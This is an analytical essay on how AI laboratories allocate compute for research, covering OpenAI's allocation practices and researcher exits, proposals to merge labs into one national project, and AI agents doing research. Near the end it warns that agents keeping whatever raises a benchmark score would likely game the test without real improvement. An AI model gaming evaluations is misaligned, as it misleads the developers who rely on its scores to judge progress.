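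Serving customers takes the same chips as research. According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects demand to exceed all the compute in the world. He said only 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, while ChatGPT had about a billion users.

### What an informative test costs

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and ten promising methods, exactly one of which works. If testing a method takes 10 units, the laboratory can test all ten and will find the right one whatever anybody thought beforehand. If a test takes 50 units, the laboratory can test only two methods, and choosing them at random finds the right one 20 per cent of the time. A director whose two choices include the right method 60 per cent of the time triples that chance, and a director prejudiced against that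 method reduces the chance to zero.

The more computing power the smallest informative test needs, the more progress depends on who chooses which tests to run. This strengthens the case for a director with good judgement and the case against one without it.

Dividing computing power equally is wasteful when each test needs more than one researcher's share. If ten researchers get 10 units each but every test needs 50, the laboratory uses its whole budget and learns nothing, unless some of them pool their shares.

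A laboratory can partly avoid the problem by running small preliminary tests, as Klein recommended for aircraft. It could spend 5 units on a rough test of each method and the remaining 50 on a full test of whichever did best. This beats full tests of two methods chosen at random as long as the rough tests rank the right method first more than 20 per cent of the time. Their success rate may be lower than that if the method's advantage appears only in large models.

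Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers have used to develop new methods. He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute. He listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in the original papers. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a large AI company owns.

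Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no compute in total. Most innovations of this kind do the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers can show that they work without training a whole model. But testing them may require many chips for a short time. One of them, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

On these figures, researchers could find many useful methods without asking a director for much computing power. However, Barnett counted only published experiments. If nine similar attempts failed for every one that succeeded, each success took ten times as much computing power as he counted. He also left out most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a very large model, which is often the part that takes the most computing power.

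The experiments are getting bigger. Excluding those that used almost no compute, Barnett found that the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or roughly a hundredfold in five years. A laboratory that doubled its research compute every year would have 32 times as much after five years, so it could run less than a third as many experiments of the typical size. But he measured how much compute researchers used, and they may run bigger experiments simply because they have more chips. He expected them to manage with smaller ones if compute became scarce.

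### How laboratories ration it

Google Brain once left much of the rationing of computing power to its researchers. David Luan, an early OpenAI employee who later helped lead Google Brain, describes the system in Chartable's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. Researchers bought chip time with credits they were given, at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work.

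Giving each researcher their own computing credits suits a field in which small tests are informative, because many people can try things without permission. But it makes large tests very hard to arrange. If a researcher needed the credits of 19 particular colleagues, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 14 per cent.

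Luan thinks that Google should have given half of its AI chips to Noam Shazeer, who rewrote the first transformer program, and that it would then have "destroyed" OpenAI. In his view, OpenAI beat Google by taking big risks and concentrating on them. Luan worked at OpenAI, and he is judging with hindsight. Google had many brilliant researchers, and it could have given half of its chips to one whose idea failed. Still, a credit market was unlikely to give one project the 50 to 60 per cent of a laboratory's compute that OpenAI gave to GPT-3.

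OpenAI still rations compute mainly from the top down. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, described the system in a Latent Space interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). Each research group ties three to five big bets to the company's main plan, and those bets get large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in. The interviewer had heard that OpenAI reviews about 300 projects every month or two. Chen named three main research areas. Three to five bets in each would make only nine to fifteen, so most of the other projects presumably depend on the flexible pools.

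Chen says that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who previously did the best research, which is why others take their opinions seriously. Kelly also wanted experts to direct research. Chen adds that a researcher can change the plan by bringing strong evidence against it. But producing that evidence in AI takes compute, so a researcher who cannot get compute may be unable to prove a manager wrong.

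Chen's account of reasoning models gives leaders more credit than Lightman's, which emphasised the researchers' evidence. Chen recalls that colleagues asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" He credits the conviction of Sutskever, Jakub Pachocki (now OpenAI's chief scientist) and others, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. Both accounts can be true, because researchers can find an idea and produce the first evidence for it, but they can't take thousands of chips away from a successful project on their own.

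### What people who left have said

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on o1, so he had benefited from that decision. He then wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning new information without losing what it learned earlier. The American Bazaar, summarizing a Financial Times report, says OpenAI repeatedly refused his requests for more resources. After a stand-off with Pachocki, he left in January 2026.

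The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models were often refused, or received too little to find out whether their ideas worked. Giving them too little could be worse than refusing, because it uses up compute without answering the question. OpenAI's defence in the article is that real-world use strengthens its research by providing faster feedback.

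Even a public promise may not protect a research team's share of computing power. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it then had to its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received this amount and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A team can't plan a year-long experiment if it can't rely on its share.

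Researchers who leave after a refusal are not neutral, and anything OpenAI gave them would have come from another project. Nobody knows whether Tworek's idea would have worked. But in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he also makes the broader criticism that all the main laboratories are improving the same transformer technology and have little room for anyone who wants to try something else. He blames intense competition, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs.

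If he is right, a researcher whose idea one laboratory rejects may not be able to pursue it at another. Capecchi controlled his grant money once he had it, so he could spend most of it on the project his reviewers disliked. A researcher at an AI company who needs a new compute allocation for every large experiment lacks that freedom. A leader could restore some of it by giving a few people a fixed amount of compute for several years, enough for at least one informative test, and letting them decide how to use it.

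Tworek also praises Anthropic for being more focused and executing better with less compute and a smaller team. This is only one man's opinion of a competitor, but it suggests that the laboratory with the most chips will not necessarily make the fastest progress.

### Merging the companies into one project

If compute is the main limit, rival companies waste a lot of it by training similar models. Suppose three companies have 100 units each, and each uses 60 for its main training run and 40 for experiments, for a total of 120 on experiments. If they merged and trained only one main model, they would have 240 left for experiments, twice as much. They could also test a method that needs 150 units, which is more than any of them has alone.

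In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). Such a programme would not have to take over the existing companies, but merging them would pool the most compute.

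Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all Western work on AGI came under one project. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that pooling compute would speed up the work but lists several ways in which the United States might lose time:

- A single project would probably be more bureaucratic.
- Fewer projects might produce fewer new ideas.
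- China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

Forethought does not estimate the size of any of these effects, and it concludes that the overall effect on speed is unclear. It tentatively opposes a merger because of the danger of concentrating power, not because of the effect on speed. It also doubts that the rising cost of training will force companies to merge, because if AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both still make money.

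Critics of a merger can also argue that the merged project would probably be run worse than the best of several rivals. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, how to find faults in a training run and which results to trust. Making these decisions well could make up for a smaller budget.

A merged project could plausibly use its compute less well than the best separate company, but it would have to be much worse to make slower progress. Suppose that quadrupling a laboratory's compute doubles its rate of progress. If four equally equipped companies merged, the new project would be faster than the best of them had been as long as it achieved more than half of what that company would have achieved with the same compute. The real threshold is probably higher, because the best company already learns from its rivals' experiments.

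A merger would also make bad management harder to notice. Zuckerberg could see that Llama 4 was disappointing because other companies had better models. The head of a single project could say that the problem was simply hard, and nobody could point to a rival that had done better. American officials learned how badly Briggs was handling uranium research partly because British scientists had made more progress.

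The Manhattan Project is also a misleading precedent for funding. No company was trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, so almost all the government's money went to work that would not otherwise have been done. Private investors are already funding AI on a larger scale, and a government that merged the AI companies would mostly be reorganising work already under way.

### Variety inside a government programme

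A single project can pursue several approaches at once. Hastings-Woodhouse advises a government project to give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will produce results, and to merge the teams later if one direction looks especially promising. Nelson recommended the same parallel strategy to the Air Force. The government project's leaders would still decide how much compute each team got.

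Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and involved much more of society. Much of their argument is about spreading the use of AI, but they also want the government to fund research approaches that companies neglect, since private money goes mainly to transformers. Apollo is an odd precedent for this, because its engineers worked towards a specified result using known physics, but the proposal is sensible. Competing laboratories tend to neglect long shots, and if Tworek is right, they are doing so now. A public fund could pay for tests too large for a university and too unusual for a company, without merging the laboratories.

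The US Department of Energy already has a large, centrally directed programme, the Genesis Mission, which it announced in late 2025. The mission aims to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across the department's national laboratories. AI agents are meant to propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, in fields from energy and new materials to nuclear security. The programme is not an attempt to build AGI. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that Rick Stevens, one of the mission's main architects, has compared its ambition to Apollo and its urgency to the Manhattan Project.

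The mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. Much of the mission is an engineering programme, because managers can list the computers and laboratories to connect and schedule the work. DARPA's chip-making service helped researchers in a similar way during Strategic Computing.

It will be harder to tell whether the mission has sped up discovery. Scientists elsewhere will also be using better AI, so the right comparison is with what the national laboratories would have achieved without the mission. If officials measure productivity by counting results, AI agents could double the count without making an important discovery. Jeannot worries that machines will produce papers faster than scientists can evaluate them. He also thinks national security and industrial competition are setting the mission's priorities. That could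 bring results sooner in the chosen fields and delay them in others, because Washington has kept tighter control over the choice of goal than over any other decision.

### When AI agents do the research

When AI agents can run thousands of experiments, choosing among approaches probably matters less in some fields. Jeannot describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth spent several weeks on a mathematical problem that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved in a few hours, after about thirty attempts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, using tools from a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. People chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. But an attempt at a mathematical problem takes very little computing power compared with training a large model, so nobody has to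 choose between approaches when an agent can try them all.

AI research is different when testing an idea means training a model, because agents add ideas and labour but use up compute. Suppose human researchers have 20 ideas and the laboratory has enough compute to test ten, or half of them. If agents raise the number of ideas to 1,000 and the compute stays the same, the laboratory can test only 1 per cent, so choosing which ideas to test matters much more. Agents would relieve the shortage only if they also found tests that need less compute. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's figures used almost no compute in total, which suggests where agents could find such tests first.

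Running thousands of tests that each use little computing power creates another problem. Suppose agents test 1,000 methods, of which five work and pass, and each worthless method has a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck. About ten worthless methods will also pass. The tests have narrowed the search from 1,000 methods to about fifteen, but if confirming each one takes 50 units of computing power, checking them all would take about 750, and somebody with 100 units can check only two.

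A bad method can pass because of flaws in the test as well as by luck. Chen says AI has an "evals crisis", because models have mastered the best-known tests and developers can train them to do well on a particular test without making them more capable in general. An agent that tries thousands of changes and keeps whatever raises the score is likely to find ways to raise it without improving the model, much as Martin Marietta's engineers found ways to pass their demonstrations. A leader could then speed up research most by paying for better tests.

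The agents may also all make the same mistake. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse groups of AI agents will search better than a single very capable one. They draw on theoretical work in which people who approach a problem differently get stuck in different places, so one can continue where another has stopped. They also cite the history of stomach ulcers, in which an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. Research on the idea nearly ended, but a few people who doubted the study kept it alive until others produced decisive evidence in the 1980s.

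Copies of one model provide much less variety than one might expect from their number, because they are likely to share its mistaken assumptions. Singer and Garzino Demo say that telling the copies to adopt different points of view helps somewhat, but that agents differ most deeply when they are trained on different data or built in different ways.

They argue their case without testing AI agents doing research, and most of their historical examples are famous successes. They also say that variety among AI agents often takes negligible resources. That may be true of agents that only discuss a problem, but each new approach needs its own experiments, and training a second large model in a different way could use more compute than all the experiments it was meant to improve.

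Competing companies already use extra compute to maintain variety, because each trains its own models. Merging them would save compute but remove some of that variety. If Tworek is right that they all work in much the same way, the loss would be smaller than one would expect from the number of companies. A director of automated research would have to decide how much compute to spend on agents that think differently before knowing whether any of them would find something the others had missed.
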